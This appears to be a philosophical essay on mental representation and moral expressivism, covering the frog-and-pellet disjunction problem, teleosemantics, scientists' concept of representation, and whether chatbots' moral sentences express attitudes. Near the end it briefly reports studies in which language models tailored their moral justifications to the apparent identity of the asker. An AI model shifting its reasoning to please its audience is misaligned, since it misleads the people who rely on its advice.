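Here H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature before anyone looks at the response, and I(s; r) is how much the response reduces that uncertainty. The result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose half the pictures in an experiment show faces and half show houses. If a brain area responds to every face and to no house, its sensitivity is 1. If it also responds to a quarter of the houses, its sensitivity drops to about 0.55.

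That lower figure fits two descriptions of the area. It may represent faces and sometimes misrepresent a house as one. Or it may always correctly represent some visual pattern that all the faces share with a quarter of the houses. Pohl and colleagues also look at whether the response varies mainly with the feature, whether it stays the same when other features change, and whether the rest of the brain uses it. In their toy example, a researcher who shows people only apples that redden as they ripen may mistake a response to colour for a response to ripeness. Better experiments can separate colour from ripeness and so narrow down what the response depends on, but they do not by themselves establish which responses are mistakes.

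### The frog and the pellet

The frog that snaps at a lead pellet as it would at a fly is responding to something small, dark and moving. It is natural to say that some state in the frog represented the pellet as a fly, and was wrong. The simplest theory of content does not allow this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls it the crude causal theory:

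A state R represents that an F is present if and only if nothing but the presence of an F ever causes R.

Because pellets also cause the frog's state, the theory implies that the state's content is something like FLY OR PELLET rather than FLY, which makes the frog right about the pellet. The content would also include anything else that causes the state, so the frog could never be wrong. Jerry Fodor, who pressed this objection in 1987, called it the *disjunction problem* (a disjunction is a statement with "or").

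Counting only the causes that operate in good conditions doesn't rule out pellets, because a frog snaps at them even in perfect light. Defining good conditions as those in which only flies set off the state would rule them out, but it assumes the content the theory was meant to explain. Fodor's own solution was that pellets cause the state only because flies do, and not the other way round. This is hard to show for the frog, since flies and pellets both set off the state by being small, dark and moving.

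### Teleosemantics

*Teleosemantics* tries to explain how a representation can be wrong by appealing to functions. The pineal gland's function is to secrete melatonin, and a damaged gland that cannot secrete any still has that function. On the usual account, an item's function is what earlier items of its type were selected for doing. Natural selection can create functions, and many teleosemanticists think learning can too. If a state's function is to indicate flies, it can fail to do so, just as a gland can fail to secrete melatonin.

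Fred Dretske made this proposal in *Misrepresentation* (1986). He says a state *indicates* a fact only if, in the circumstances, the probability of that fact given the state is 1. Indication therefore cannot be false, but something whose function is to indicate may fail to do so. His test case was a kind of ocean bacterium whose tiny internal magnets pull it towards magnetic north, which leads it down into sediment that contains little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium may swim upwards and die.

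This counts as an error only if the magnets' function was to indicate sediment with little oxygen. If their function was to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly. Selection for indicating the sediment was also selection for indicating the field, so we cannot determine from the history of selection which of the two is the content. Dretske answered that a creature has determinate contents only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. But this condition seems to exclude innate perceptual systems, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

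Ruth Millikan determines a representation's content by looking at its user, which she calls the *consumer*. David Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates the idea with monkeys that run up trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. Each call is true when the listeners' response to it would help them survive. In the frog, the visual system produces a signal and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue consumes it. That mechanism spread because it fed the frog's ancestors, which it did when the signal coincided with food. Millikan concludes that the signal's content is that there is frog food at that place and time, which is false if the frog is responding to a pellet.

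Karen Neander objected that a fly also fails to help the frog if it carries a disease or if a crow is standing nearby. By Millikan's reasoning, the content should then be something like *healthy food with no crow about*. Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of signalling these conditions only if the frog's eyes received information about them, which they do not. But the frog's eyes do not distinguish pellets from flies either. Millikan can say that small, dark, moving things in ponds are usually food, but presumably they are usually healthy food too.

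In Neander's own theory, a state's content depends on what the state responds to. Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* summarises the theory as the claim that a simple perceptual state has the content F if and only if its function is to be an effect of F. A rival version requires instead that the state have the function of varying with F. A fly's size, darkness and movement affect a frog's eye, but its nutritional value does not. On Neander's view, the frog therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and it represents the pellet correctly. It would misrepresent if, for example, brain damage triggered the state when nothing small, dark and moving was there.

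So the snap at the pellet is an error on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's, although both theories allow for error. Someone who calls a state mistaken must claim that it has a function and also say which of the things that occurred together in its history it had the function of tracking.

Donald Davidson's Swampman raises a more general problem. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate talks just as he does, but it has no history, so on these theories it has no functions and no thoughts about anything. Many people find this incredible. Teleosemanticists can answer that they are investigating what content is, as chemists investigated what water is, and that recognising thoughts in everyday life doesn't make us experts on their nature. This is a fair defence of the method, but not independent evidence that history matters.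 In *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blogger describes three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University who thought nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem, though the blogger thought these theories had made important progress.

### Representing by structure

A chart does not represent a harbour by reacting to it. It does so because the relations between marks on the paper match the relations between places at sea. Let *f* be a mapping that pairs each mark with a place. The mapping preserves a relation R among the marks if there is a relation S among the places such that, for any marks *a* and *b*,

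R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b))

For example, R could be "is higher on the page than" and S "is further north than". Chris Swoyer explained in *Structural Representation and Surrogative Reasoning* (1991) that such mappings are useful because they let us reason about the vehicle and draw conclusions about what it stands for, as when the sailor measures a distance on the chart to find out how far she has to sail.

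Unfortunately, mappings of this kind are easy to find. Any four coffee cups of different weights can be paired with cities, the lightest with Edinburgh, the next with Newcastle, then Leeds, then London. "Is lighter than" now matches "is further north than", but the cups are not a map of Britain. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman argued against Bertrand Russell that, given enough objects, there is always some relation among them with whatever structure one likes. When mappings are this easy to find, nothing counts as an error, because cups that fit the cities badly under one pairing will fit them under another.

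Cummins holds that a representation has its content however it is used, and that its use settles only the target. This gives him a clear account of error, but it also commits him to saying that the cups represent the four cities and countless other things with the same structure. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), instead requires that a system *exploit* the correspondence, so that the correspondence contributes to its success at some task.

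An example that William Ramsey adapted from Cummins shows the difference. A toy car gets round an S-shaped bend because a pin runs along an S-shaped groove inside the car and turns the wheels. If the groove were straight, the car would hit the wall. Nothing comparable depends on the weights of the cups.

Shea's biological example is the rat's hippocampus, which contains cells that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and Shea argues that rats use these links to plan routes. If so, the links represent which places are near each other. But exploitation requires a standard of success, which Shea takes from what evolution, learning or a designer has shaped the system to achieve. To exclude the coffee cups, a structural theory therefore still needs something like the functions of teleosemantics.

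### Stricter and looser standards

Ramsey thinks many scientists apply the word "representation" to things that don't qualify. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he asks anyone who posits a representation to show that it functions as one, and that calling it a representation explains something that a causal description would not. Internal maps and models pass his test because the system uses them as stand-ins for something else. Mere detectors fail it, such as a cell that fires when an edge appears and so triggers further processing. He compares such a cell to the firing pin of a gun, which reliably links the trigger to the shot without representing the trigger.

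A follower of Dretske can answer that the cell acquired its role because its firing correlates with edges. But gunmakers also put the pin where it is because it moves when someone pulls the trigger. If that history does not make the pin a representation, anyone who thinks the cell is one has to find some other difference between the two.

Tyler Burge draws the line elsewhere. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) he distinguishes representing the world from *registering* information about it, which requires only states that depend reliably on the world and have a biological function. He argues that perceptual representation begins with *constancies*, capacities to pick out the same property even when the stimulation of the senses changes. A door looks rectangular as it swings open, although its image on the retina changes shape. The bacterium has no such capacity and goes where the magnetic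 field pulls it. A frog would have a constancy if it snapped at nearby flies but ignored a distant crow whose image on its retina was just as small.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Burge's objection to teleosemantics resembles Ramsey's objection to detectors. Both think that "represents" adds nothing to some explanations that already mention causes and functions. But some teleosemantic theories now require constancy mechanisms, as Burge does, so a theorist can accept that requirement and still explain content by functions.

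Frances Egan thinks that the content cognitive scientists ascribe to a state is not part of the essential theory of how the system works. Her main example in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014) is David Marr's theory of vision, on which an early stage of vision computes

∇²G ∗ I

where I is the brightness of the image at each point, G is a function that blurs it slightly, and ∇² measures how the slope of the brightness changes. The points where the result changes sign mark sharp changes in brightness, which often lie along the edges of objects. Egan holds that the theory's essential claim is that the system computes this mathematical function. The same device could compute the same function in an ear, where it would have nothing to do with edges. Scientists add the word "edge" as a *gloss*, to connect the computation with the ability they want to explain, which is seeing.

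Egan's view explains why scientists can use the word productively without agreeing on a theory of content. But Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, doubts that views on which content depends on explanatory purposes are a stable alternative. She argues that, when pressed, they risk turning into dualism about content, a denial that content exists, or the naturalistic theories they were meant to replace. One problem is that scientists' purposes are themselves about something, so if all content depended on someone's purposes, we would first need to explain the content of those purposes. Egan can avoid this by applying her view only to the states that computational theories posit, and leaving scientists' own thoughts to another theory.

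### How scientists use the word

Favela and Machery surveyed researchers to test whether they have a precise concept of representation. They sent 14,338 emails, mostly to academics in the United States, and advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. They analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers from the 736 people who completed the survey.

Participants read four short accounts of experiments, in random order, in which part of a brain responded to pictures such as faces or houses. After each one, they rated six descriptions of the response on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). Three were intentional (the brain activity *represents*, *is about* or *identifies* the stimulus), and two were causal (it *responds to* or *processes* the stimulus). The sixth was that it *carries information* about the stimulus.

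In three of the experiments, different participants saw different versions:

- *Scale.* The response came from a single neuron or from a whole brain area. This made very little difference to the answers.
- *Specificity.* The area responded only to faces, or to faces and houses. Participants agreed more with the six descriptions overall when it responded only to faces. For "represents" alone, psychologists showed a small but significant effect and neuroscientists did not.
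- *Function.* Some participants also learned that the area belonged to a wider network involved in recognising faces. Favela and Machery found no evidence that this affected the answers about "represents".

In the remaining experiment, an area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists were on average unwilling to call this a misrepresentation, though philosophers were less reluctant.

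A very large majority in all three disciplines agreed that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists were asked whether a particular brain response represented its stimulus, their average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree". Individual answers clustered around that average rather than splitting into two confident camps. These researchers were much more willing to say that the brain responded to the stimulus or carried information about it. Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation may be too imprecise to distinguish representations from natural signs, and that scientists should consider reforming it or giving it up.

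The results are better evidence that the concept of representation is imprecise than that it needs reform. Andrew Richmond (2023), in a commentary with the same title, points out that concepts do more than sort things into kinds. Engineers use fluid mechanics to model traffic, and a survey that asked them whether traffic is a fluid would miss how they use the concept. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, argue that the word is ambiguous because nobody yet knows what a successful explanation of perception or memory will look like. Favela and Machery have since softened their position. According to The Transmitter (2025), they argue in a follow-up piece that it may be fine for researchers to use the word in slightly different ways.

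The neutral answers may also have been sensible. A few sentences and a graph might not be enough to decide whether a brain area represents faces, and a single response to a house could be noise. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa give an example in which scientists do go beyond correlation. People see spots of light when they press on their closed eyes, because cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists still say these cells represent light, because their response to light is the one that matters for vision. Even so, the survey is a reason for caution when scientists write that a state "represents" something, since they may not mean that the state could be wrong.

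### Maps and edge detectors

A map of Calais is clearly a representation, since it has content and can be wrong. But its intentionality is derived, because the ink on the paper would not be about Calais if nobody had made or used it as a map. So showing that a thing is representational doesn't show that it has original intentionality. The map is still about Calais, though, so it isn't an example of representation without aboutness.

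Edge detectors show how representation can differ from linguistic meaning. Some cells in the primary visual cortex fire most when a line or edge at a certain angle appears in a certain part of the visual field. Pohl and colleagues treat these cells as a canonical example of neural representation, while Ramsey would call them mere detectors. But if a cell's function is to signal vertical edges, teleosemanticists can say that its firing has roughly the content VERTICAL EDGE HERE, and that the firing is wrong when an electrode causes it in the dark.

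Even so, the cell's firing means nothing in any language. No community has a convention for using it, and nobody produces it to communicate. "Vertical edge here" is a scientist's English description of the content, which would be the same if English had never existed. Millikan would compare the firing to a sentence, because both pass from a producer to a consumer, and one could call both "meaningful" for that reason. But the word would then no longer distinguish a signal inside one animal's brain from an expression of a public language.

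The difference is easy to overlook in a language model, because its internal states help to produce English words. But a state that represents PLURAL is not the word "plural". A model could use that state to choose "are" over "is" without ever producing the word "plural".

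## Expressivism: meaning explained without representation

An edge detector may represent something without meaning anything in a language. In a footnote, Grindrod allows for the opposite case, where a sentence means something in a language without representing anything. Expressivists think moral sentences work this way, and a few everyday words provide simpler examples.

### "Ouch" and "damn"

English learners have to learn the word "ouch", since French speakers say "aïe" instead. But if someone stubs a toe and says "ouch", nobody can reply "that's false". In *The Meaning of Ouch and Oops*, a lecture that has circulated since the late 1990s, the philosopher David Kaplan called such words *expressives* and explained their meaning by saying when they are used correctly. "Ouch" is correct when the speaker is in pain, and "oops" when the speaker has just noticed a minor mishap. On his account,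 "ouch" carries the same information as "I am in pain" but displays the pain instead of describing it.

A rule for using a word correctly need not be a condition for accuracy. It is incorrect to say "hello" on leaving a party, yet "hello" does not represent the speaker as having just arrived. Similarly, a man who says "ouch" when he isn't in pain may mislead his listeners, but that doesn't show that "ouch" represents anything.

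Other expressives occur in sentences that do represent something. "That damn dog is on the sofa" is true if the dog is on the sofa, and "damn" adds the speaker's irritation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* cites the linguist Christopher Potts's suggestion that such words convey the speaker's attitude even in reports of what somebody else thinks. If Tom says "Sue believes that damn dog is on the sofa", the irritation is Tom's. But if Tom says "Sue believes that lying is wrong", he ascribes disapproval to Sue and may feel none himself. Expressivists therefore need a more elaborate theory for "wrong" than for "damn".

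### Moral sentences

Expressivism about morality is a form of *non-cognitivism*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* defines as the view that moral sentences do not have truth conditions in any substantial sense and that the states of mind they express are not beliefs. Expressivists add that "lying is wrong" is meaningful because it conventionally expresses disapproval of lying or a plan not to lie, not because it represents a moral fact.

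Expressing an attitude is different from reporting it. "I disapprove of lying" reports the speaker's disapproval and is false if the speaker doesn't disapprove. A crowd that boos a referee expresses disapproval without reporting it. Expressivists compare "lying is wrong" to the booing.

Expressivism has become more ambitious over time. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer claimed that telling a thief "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that he stole it. "Wrongly" adds disapproval, much as a tone of horror would. Ayer was a logical positivist and thought that a sentence makes a factual claim only if it is true by definition or if observation could count for or against it. Moral sentences seemed meaningful without passing this test, so he had to explain them another way.

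C. L. Stevenson wanted to explain moral arguments too. Two friends choosing a restaurant may agree about all the facts and still have what he called a disagreement in attitude, because one wants music with dinner and the other doesn't. He thought moral disputes usually involve this kind of disagreement as well as disagreement about facts. From the 1980s, Simon Blackburn set out to show that people who only express attitudes are still entitled to talk of moral truth and moral mistakes, a programme he called *quasi-realism*. Allan Gibbard proposed in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that moral judgements express the acceptance of norms, and in *Thinking How to Live* (2003) that they express plans about what to do.

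An important argument for all these views appeals to motivation. People who sincerely say that lying is wrong usually have some inclination not to lie. This is easy to explain if the judgement is itself a desire-like attitude, and harder if it is a belief and beliefs do not motivate action without a desire. Critics reply that there could be *amoralists*, people who accept that lying is wrong but are not moved at all. R. M. Hare answered that amoralists use "wrong" as if in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. Many critics are not convinced that this explains every amoralist, but a machine could easily use moral words in this way.

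### The Frege-Geach problem

In the 1960s Peter Geach, drawing on Gottlob Frege, pointed out that people also use moral sentences as parts of longer ones. Consider this argument:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong.
3. Therefore, getting your brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is valid, meaning that anyone who accepts the premises is committed to the conclusion. Asserting premise 1 expresses disapproval of lying, but asserting premise 2 doesn't, because a person who sees no harm in lying can accept it. If the meaning of "lying is wrong" were just the disapproval it expresses, the words would mean different things in the two premises. The argument would then be as bad as inferring that Barclays is beside a river because it is a bank, an example Woods uses in *The Frege-Geach Problem*.

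A theory on which "lying is wrong" represents something can easily answer that the sentence represents the same thing in both premises, though the speaker asserts it only in the first. Expressivists need something else that stays the same. Woods notes that "lying is wrong" fits in either half of a conditional, whereas a command fits in the "then" half, as in "If there's beer, get me one", but makes no sense in the "if" half, as in "If get me a beer, there's beer". So expressivists can't just point out that commands also occur in conditionals.

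In 1984 Blackburn suggested that a conditional expresses an attitude towards combinations of attitudes. Premise 2 would express disapproval of the combination of disapproving of lying and not disapproving of getting your brother to lie. A person who accepted both premises but not the conclusion would have the combination they disapprove of. Mark van Roojen objected that "It is wrong to disapprove of lying and not of getting your brother to lie" seems to express the same attitude as premise 2. But replacing premise 2 with that sentence makes the argument invalid. A person can reject the conclusion and admit that this puts them in a state they disapprove of, without contradicting themselves. Blackburn later said that conditionals express commitments, which avoids this objection but raises the question of why certain commitments conflict.

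### Gibbard's answer

Gibbard models the content of a moral judgement by the plans it rules out. If the only acts are lying and getting your brother to lie, there are four possible plans, since a plan either forbids each act or doesn't. The table shows which of these plans each sentence leaves open.

| Plan | Forbids lying | Forbids getting your brother to lie | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Conclusion |
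|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | open | open | open |
| B | yes | no | open | ruled out | ruled out |
| C | no | yes | ruled out | open | open |
| D | no | no | ruled out | open | ruled out |

Premise 1 leaves plans A and B. Premise 2, the conditional, rules out any plan that forbids lying but allows getting your brother to lie, so it rules out B. Only A is compatible with both premises, and A forbids getting your brother to lie. Someone who accepts the premises and denies the conclusion has therefore ruled out every plan. The method also shows when an argument is invalid. Premise 2 and the conclusion leave A and C, and C doesn't forbid lying, so they don't imply that lying is wrong.

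"Lying is wrong" now contributes the set {A, B} wherever it occurs. To get the content of the conditional, Gibbard combines the plans that its first half rules out, {C, D}, with the plans that its second half leaves open, {A, C}, which gives {A, C, D}.

The full theory pairs each plan with a way the world might be, to handle sentences that mix morality and fact. Suppose the only factual question is whether Sam lies. The four plans and two possible worlds then make eight pairs, and "Lying is wrong, but Sam lies" leaves two of them, plans A and B, each paired with the world in which Sam lies. A complete plan in Gibbard's sense covers every situation a person could be in, which no real person's plan does.

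The calculation is correct, but it doesn't show that moral sentences express plans. As James Dreier pointed out, a moral realist could use the same table. She would read "plan A" as "the moral theory on which both acts are wrong" and say that premise 1 expresses the belief that either A or B is the true theory. Gibbard's view is expressivist because he claims that ruling out a plan is a state of mind like deciding or intending, and the table can't establish that.

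### Schroeder's objections

Mark Schroeder, in *Being For* (2008), argues that expressivists have assumed the very conflicts between attitudes that they needed to explain. He develops a difficulty about the word "not" that Nicholas Unwin had raised. There are three places to put it in "Ann thinks that lying is wrong":

- Ann does *not* think that lying is wrong.
- Ann thinks that lying is *not* wrong.
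- Ann thinks that *not* lying is wrong.

"Ann thinks lying is wrong" can be negated in three ways: Ann does not think lying is wrong, she thinks lying is not wrong, or she thinks not lying is wrong. If the thought is explained as disapproval, "Ann disapproves of lying" can be negated in only two ways. She may not disapprove of lying, which matches the first negation, or she may disapprove of not lying, which matches the third. Nothing matches the second, in which she thinks lying is permissible. An expressivist can add a further attitude, such as tolerance, and say that it conflicts with disapproval, but Schroeder asks why the two conflict. The belief that it is raining conflicts with the belief that it is not raining because their contents contradict each other. Tolerating lying and disapproving of lying have the same content, so the conflict must come from the attitudes themselves.

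Gibbard's table does distinguish the cases. If Ann is undecided, all four plans remain open, and if she thinks that lying is permissible, she has ruled out A and B. Schroeder replies that we need to know what state of mind she is in when she has ruled out A and B. Ann does not plan to lie just because she thinks lying is permissible, and Gibbard seems to identify her state only as whatever disagrees with a plan not to lie.

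Schroeder tries to do better with a single attitude, which he calls *being for* something. To think that lying is wrong is to be for blaming people for lying. This gives "not" a third place, because Ann can be for *not* blaming people for lying, and that conflicts with being for blaming them in the way two beliefs conflict. But "Either lying is wrong or the dog is on the sofa" must also express a single state of mind, so Schroeder has to treat ordinary belief as being for something too. To believe that the dog is on the sofa is to be for proceeding as if it is. He needs a second attitude alongside this one to make negation work for ordinary beliefs, and he expects more trouble with tense, with "must" and "might", and with "all" and "some". He concludes that the prospects for expressivism are poor.

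Woods considers the objections serious but not decisive, because approving and disapproving of the same act clearly conflict, and nobody has a good explanation of why beliefs with contradictory contents conflict either. That seems right, but it only shows that expressivists are no worse off than their opponents in explaining conflict. Their opponents still have a simpler account of "if". Schroeder's construction also matters for the footnote, because if even "the dog is on the sofa" gets its meaning from an attitude of being for something, moral sentences are no longer an exception to a rule that other sentences follow.

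### What the attitude is about

If an expressivist theory of this kind works, "Lying is wrong" is meaningful without representing lying as having a moral property. But the disapproval it expresses is still directed at lying. Brentano's examples of directedness included love and hate, and disapproval also has Chisholm's marks of intentionality. People can disapprove of human cloning even if nobody clones a human being. A woman can disapprove of what the masked man did without disapproving of what her brother did, even if her brother was the masked man. So expressivism separates being meaningful from being representational, but not from being intentional.

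How far expressivism separates "meaningful" from "representational" depends on what "representational" covers. The word "lying" stands for lying in this sentence as in any other, so expressivists deny only that the sentence as a whole represents. John Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), also counted desires as representations. A desire to drink represents the conditions that would satisfy it, although it isn't false if the person doesn't drink. In this sense a plan not to lie is a representation too, and a sentence that expresses it might count as representational. Expressivists can accept this, because they deny only that the sentence represents something accurately or inaccurately. If Ann plans not to lie and then lies, the mistake is in what she did, not in her plan.

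"Ouch" may be a more radical example. If pain is a sensation that isn't directed at anything, then "ouch" has a meaning in English but doesn't represent anything or express anything intentional. However, some philosophers argue that a pain in the toe represents damage to the toe. On their view, "ouch" expresses a state that is both intentional and representational.

Two related theories separate these notions differently. *Hybrid expressivists* say that "lying is wrong" expresses both disapproval and an ordinary belief. A speaker might, for example, believe that lying violates people's rights and disapprove of whatever does so. The belief then explains how the sentence works logically in conditionals, but the sentence represents lying as violating rights, so it is no longer an example of meaning without representation. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons hold instead that moral judgements are beliefs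 that do not represent the world as being any particular way. If they are right, someone could show that a system has moral beliefs without showing that it represents moral facts. Critics may suspect that this only redefines "belief", and Horgan and Timmons reply by appealing to what it is like to make a moral judgement.

### Creeping minimalism

Most expressivists today are happy to say "It is true that lying is wrong". They can do so by adopting *minimalism* about truth, on which calling a sentence true adds nothing to asserting it:

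"Lying is wrong" is true if and only if lying is wrong.

On this view, no special relation to a moral fact makes the sentence true. But other words can be treated the same way. If "represents" is equally undemanding, then "lying is wrong" represents that lying is wrong, simply because it is a meaningful sentence that can follow "that". Expressivists can also say that people believe that lying is wrong, and that lying has the property of being wrong. In *Meta-ethics and the Problem of Creeping Minimalism* (2004), Dreier observed that expressivists then seem to agree with realists about everything, which makes it hard to say what the dispute was.

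His solution was to look at how each side explains moral thought. To explain what it is for Ann to believe that lying is wrong, a realist will at some point mention wrongness, while an expressivist will mention only Ann's attitudes and plans. Simpson, in *Solving the Problem of Creeping Minimalism*, calls this answer "almost correct". It suggests two senses of "represents". In the thin sense, a declarative sentence represents whatever it says. In the thick sense, it represents a fact only if that fact helps explain why the sentence has its meaning.

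Under minimalism, every meaningful declarative sentence, including a moral one, is representational in the thin sense. This gives Grindrod's footnote only weak support. Anyone who already accepts that a chatbot's sentence means that lying is wrong may add that it represents that lying is wrong, but nothing follows about what is inside the chatbot or how it is connected to the world. The thin sense also doesn't cover everything meaningful. "Ouch" is meaningful, but "It is true that ouch" is nonsense, and "Shut the door" means something although it does not say that anything is so.

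Minimalism also gives expressivists only limited help. Dreier imagines a community that greets Bob by calling out "Bob is hiyo". The sentence has the grammar of a description, and a minimalist can say that it is true if and only if Bob is hiyo. But nobody would know what "If Bob is hiyo, there is a dingo about" means. Putting an expression into the form of a statement isn't enough to give it a content that it can contribute to longer sentences, so expressivists still need an account like Gibbard's.

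### Semantics or metasemantics

Michael Ridge and Matthew Chrisman, among others, think expressivism should be understood as metasemantics, a theory of why moral sentences have the meanings they do, rather than as a theory of what those meanings are. Linguists could then give "lying is wrong" the same kind of meaning as any other sentence, perhaps truth conditions, and use their usual rules for "if" and "not". The expressivist would add that the sentence has that meaning because of the attitudes people use it to express. Golub, in *metasemantic expressivism and the question of realism part 2*, says this reading fits Dreier's solution well, because Dreier also distinguished the two sides by how they explain content.

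Woods worries that this moves the problem elsewhere. Semanticists can assign truth conditions to "lying is wrong", but the metasemantic expressivist has to show that attitudes of approval and disapproval could give the sentence those truth conditions. He also thinks the main reason Ridge's theory handles conditionals easily is that it is a hybrid theory and can rely on an ordinary belief.

On the semantic reading of expressivism, Grindrod sets aside a kind of meaning without representation in his footnote. On the metasemantic reading, moral sentences may have ordinary contents that come from an unusual source. Grindrod investigates the source of meaning when he applies metasemantic theories of linguistic content to language models, so on this reading he sets aside a possible answer to his own question for part of the language.

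### A model that outputs "lying is wrong"

Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot whether she may lie to her parents, and its answer includes "Lying is wrong". If expressivism is true of English, there are at least three views of that output.

Even if a chatbot has no attitudes, expressivism alone doesn't imply that it expresses nothing or that its sentences are meaningless. That inference resembles the general argument from missing intentions in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a sentence can conventionally express an attitude that the speaker lacks. A man who says "I apologise" without feeling sorry has still apologised. If an amoralist says "lying is wrong", his listeners understand him, even if they would call him insincere. To infer that a chatbot's sentences are meaningless, one would have to show that a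 speaker who never has any attitudes differs in this respect from one who lacks them on a particular occasion.

On a second view, the sentence keeps its conventional meaning. English speakers use "lying is wrong" to express disapproval of lying, and the chatbot has produced an English sentence. This fits Grindrod's claim that linguistic intentionality depends on a language that already exists. The teenager can understand the sentence, disagree with it and draw conclusions from it, whether or not the chatbot feels anything. But the sentence doesn't show that anyone disapproves of her plan, just as an apology printed on a ticket machine doesn't show that anyone is sorry.

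Dogkas's 2026 workshop paper, *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, applies expressivism directly to language models. He holds that a model has no attitudes of its own, and that its moral sentences express a compressed average of the attitudes in its training text. He first argues that because models can't track moral facts, we shouldn't understand their moral language as realists understand ours. But if expressivism is true, people don't track moral facts either, so this can't distinguish people from models. If realism is true, "lying is wrong" states the same thing whoever produces it, just as a parrot's ignorance of geography doesn't change what "Paris is in France" means in English.

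A separate difficulty with the claim about averages is that evidence of an attitude need not express it. A newspaper's report that 70 per cent of its readers disapprove of hunting is evidence of their disapproval, but it doesn't express that disapproval for them. A model's output may likewise indicate what the people who wrote its training text disapproved of, but that would only be natural meaning in Grice's sense. Dogkas sometimes writes that the output expresses human attitudes and sometimes that it only simulates expressing them, and his theory needs an argument that it does express them.

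The third view is that the model's sentence expresses a state inside the model that plays the role disapproval plays in a person. There is evidence that models have internal states related to morality. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) compared the vectors that BERT, an early language model from Google, produces for short descriptions of actions. The vectors varied most along a direction that roughly separated things one should do from things one shouldn't, with "kill people" at the negative end. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later work used simple linear methods to read categories of moral concern from the activations of larger models, particularly in the middle layers.

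An expressivist should hesitate to treat these results as evidence that the model disapproves of killing. A direction that separates killing from helping may only encode the fact that people disapprove of killing, and an anthropologist can know such a fact about a community whose values she rejects. She would then use "wrong" in what Hare called the inverted-commas sense, to report the community's attitude without expressing her own. Disapproval is supposed to guide choices, so the relevant evidence would be that the same state makes the model less likely to deceive someone when deception would help it complete a task. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* also cites studies in which models made concrete judgements that did not match their stated principles and adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. This is some evidence against a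 stable attitude, but it is not decisive, because people do both of these things.

Good answers to moral questions don't show whether a model has moral attitudes or only an anthropologist's knowledge of other people's. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that on one set of test scenarios, most models chose the commonsense action in clear cases and expressed suitable uncertainty in ambiguous ones. A system that disapproved of the right things would answer this way, but so would one that had learned where people agree and disagree.

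A model's denial that it has moral attitudes doesn't settle the matter either. A chatbot may write "Lying is wrong, but as a language model I don't disapprove of anything". *Expressivism and Moore's Paradox* argues that if moral claims expressed attitudes the way assertions express beliefs, denying the attitude should sound as absurd as "It is raining, but I don't believe it". The paper finds no such absurdity, and takes this as evidence against expressivism or against its usual account of expression. If the argument is right, the chatbot's disclaimer is coherent and doesn't change the meaning of "Lying is wrong". But the disclaimer may just repeat what the model learned in training to write about itself, so it is poor evidence that the model lacks the attitude.

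### How much the footnote leaves out

Expressivism would cover ordinary outputs of language models, not only occasional moralising, which makes it harder to set aside. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, describe language models as increasingly working as moral advisers and as agents that make ethical decisions. Most non-cognitivists also now extend their theory beyond morality to evaluative and normative language in general, including judgements about what it is rational to do. If they are right, the meanings of "You should back up your files first", "this paragraph is clearer" and "the second job is the better offer" would also be explained without representation. Assistants routinely produce such sentences when people ask them for advice.

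The omission does little damage to Grindrod's main argument, since an expressivist can agree that an output gets its meaning from the language it belongs to. It matters more when someone assessing evidence treats "meaningful", "intentional" and "representational" as synonyms. A researcher might find no state in a model that represents moral facts and conclude that its moral sentences are meaningless. An expressivist would reply that human brains have no such states either, yet human moral sentences are meaningful. Another researcher might find a state that represents which acts people call wrong and conclude that the model means "wrong" as people do. On an expressivist account, an anthropologist could have that knowledge without sharing people's disapproval, so the researcher would still have to look for disapproval in the model.

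## Meaning explained by inference and use

Expressivists explain how "lying is wrong" can mean something without representing a moral fact, and most of them leave "the dog is on the sofa" to some other theory. *Inferentialists* explain both sentences in the same way. They think an expression's meaning is its role in reasoning, which consists of what entitles people to use it and what follows when they do. This view is narrower than the slogan that meaning is use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* points out that hammers and the word "um" have a use but no meaning. "Um" has no role in reasoning because nobody can give a reason for it or draw a conclusion from it.

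### Red, coloured, not green

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars developed this idea in the 1950s. A parrot could learn to squawk "red" whenever it saw something red. Sellars thought that having the concept takes more, because a person who understands "red" also knows that red things are coloured and that nothing red all over is green. He called the step from "This is red" to "This is coloured" a *material* inference. Logicians often treat such a step as leaving out a premise, "Everything red is coloured". Sellars thought the inference was good without that premise, and that accepting the inference was part of understanding "red".

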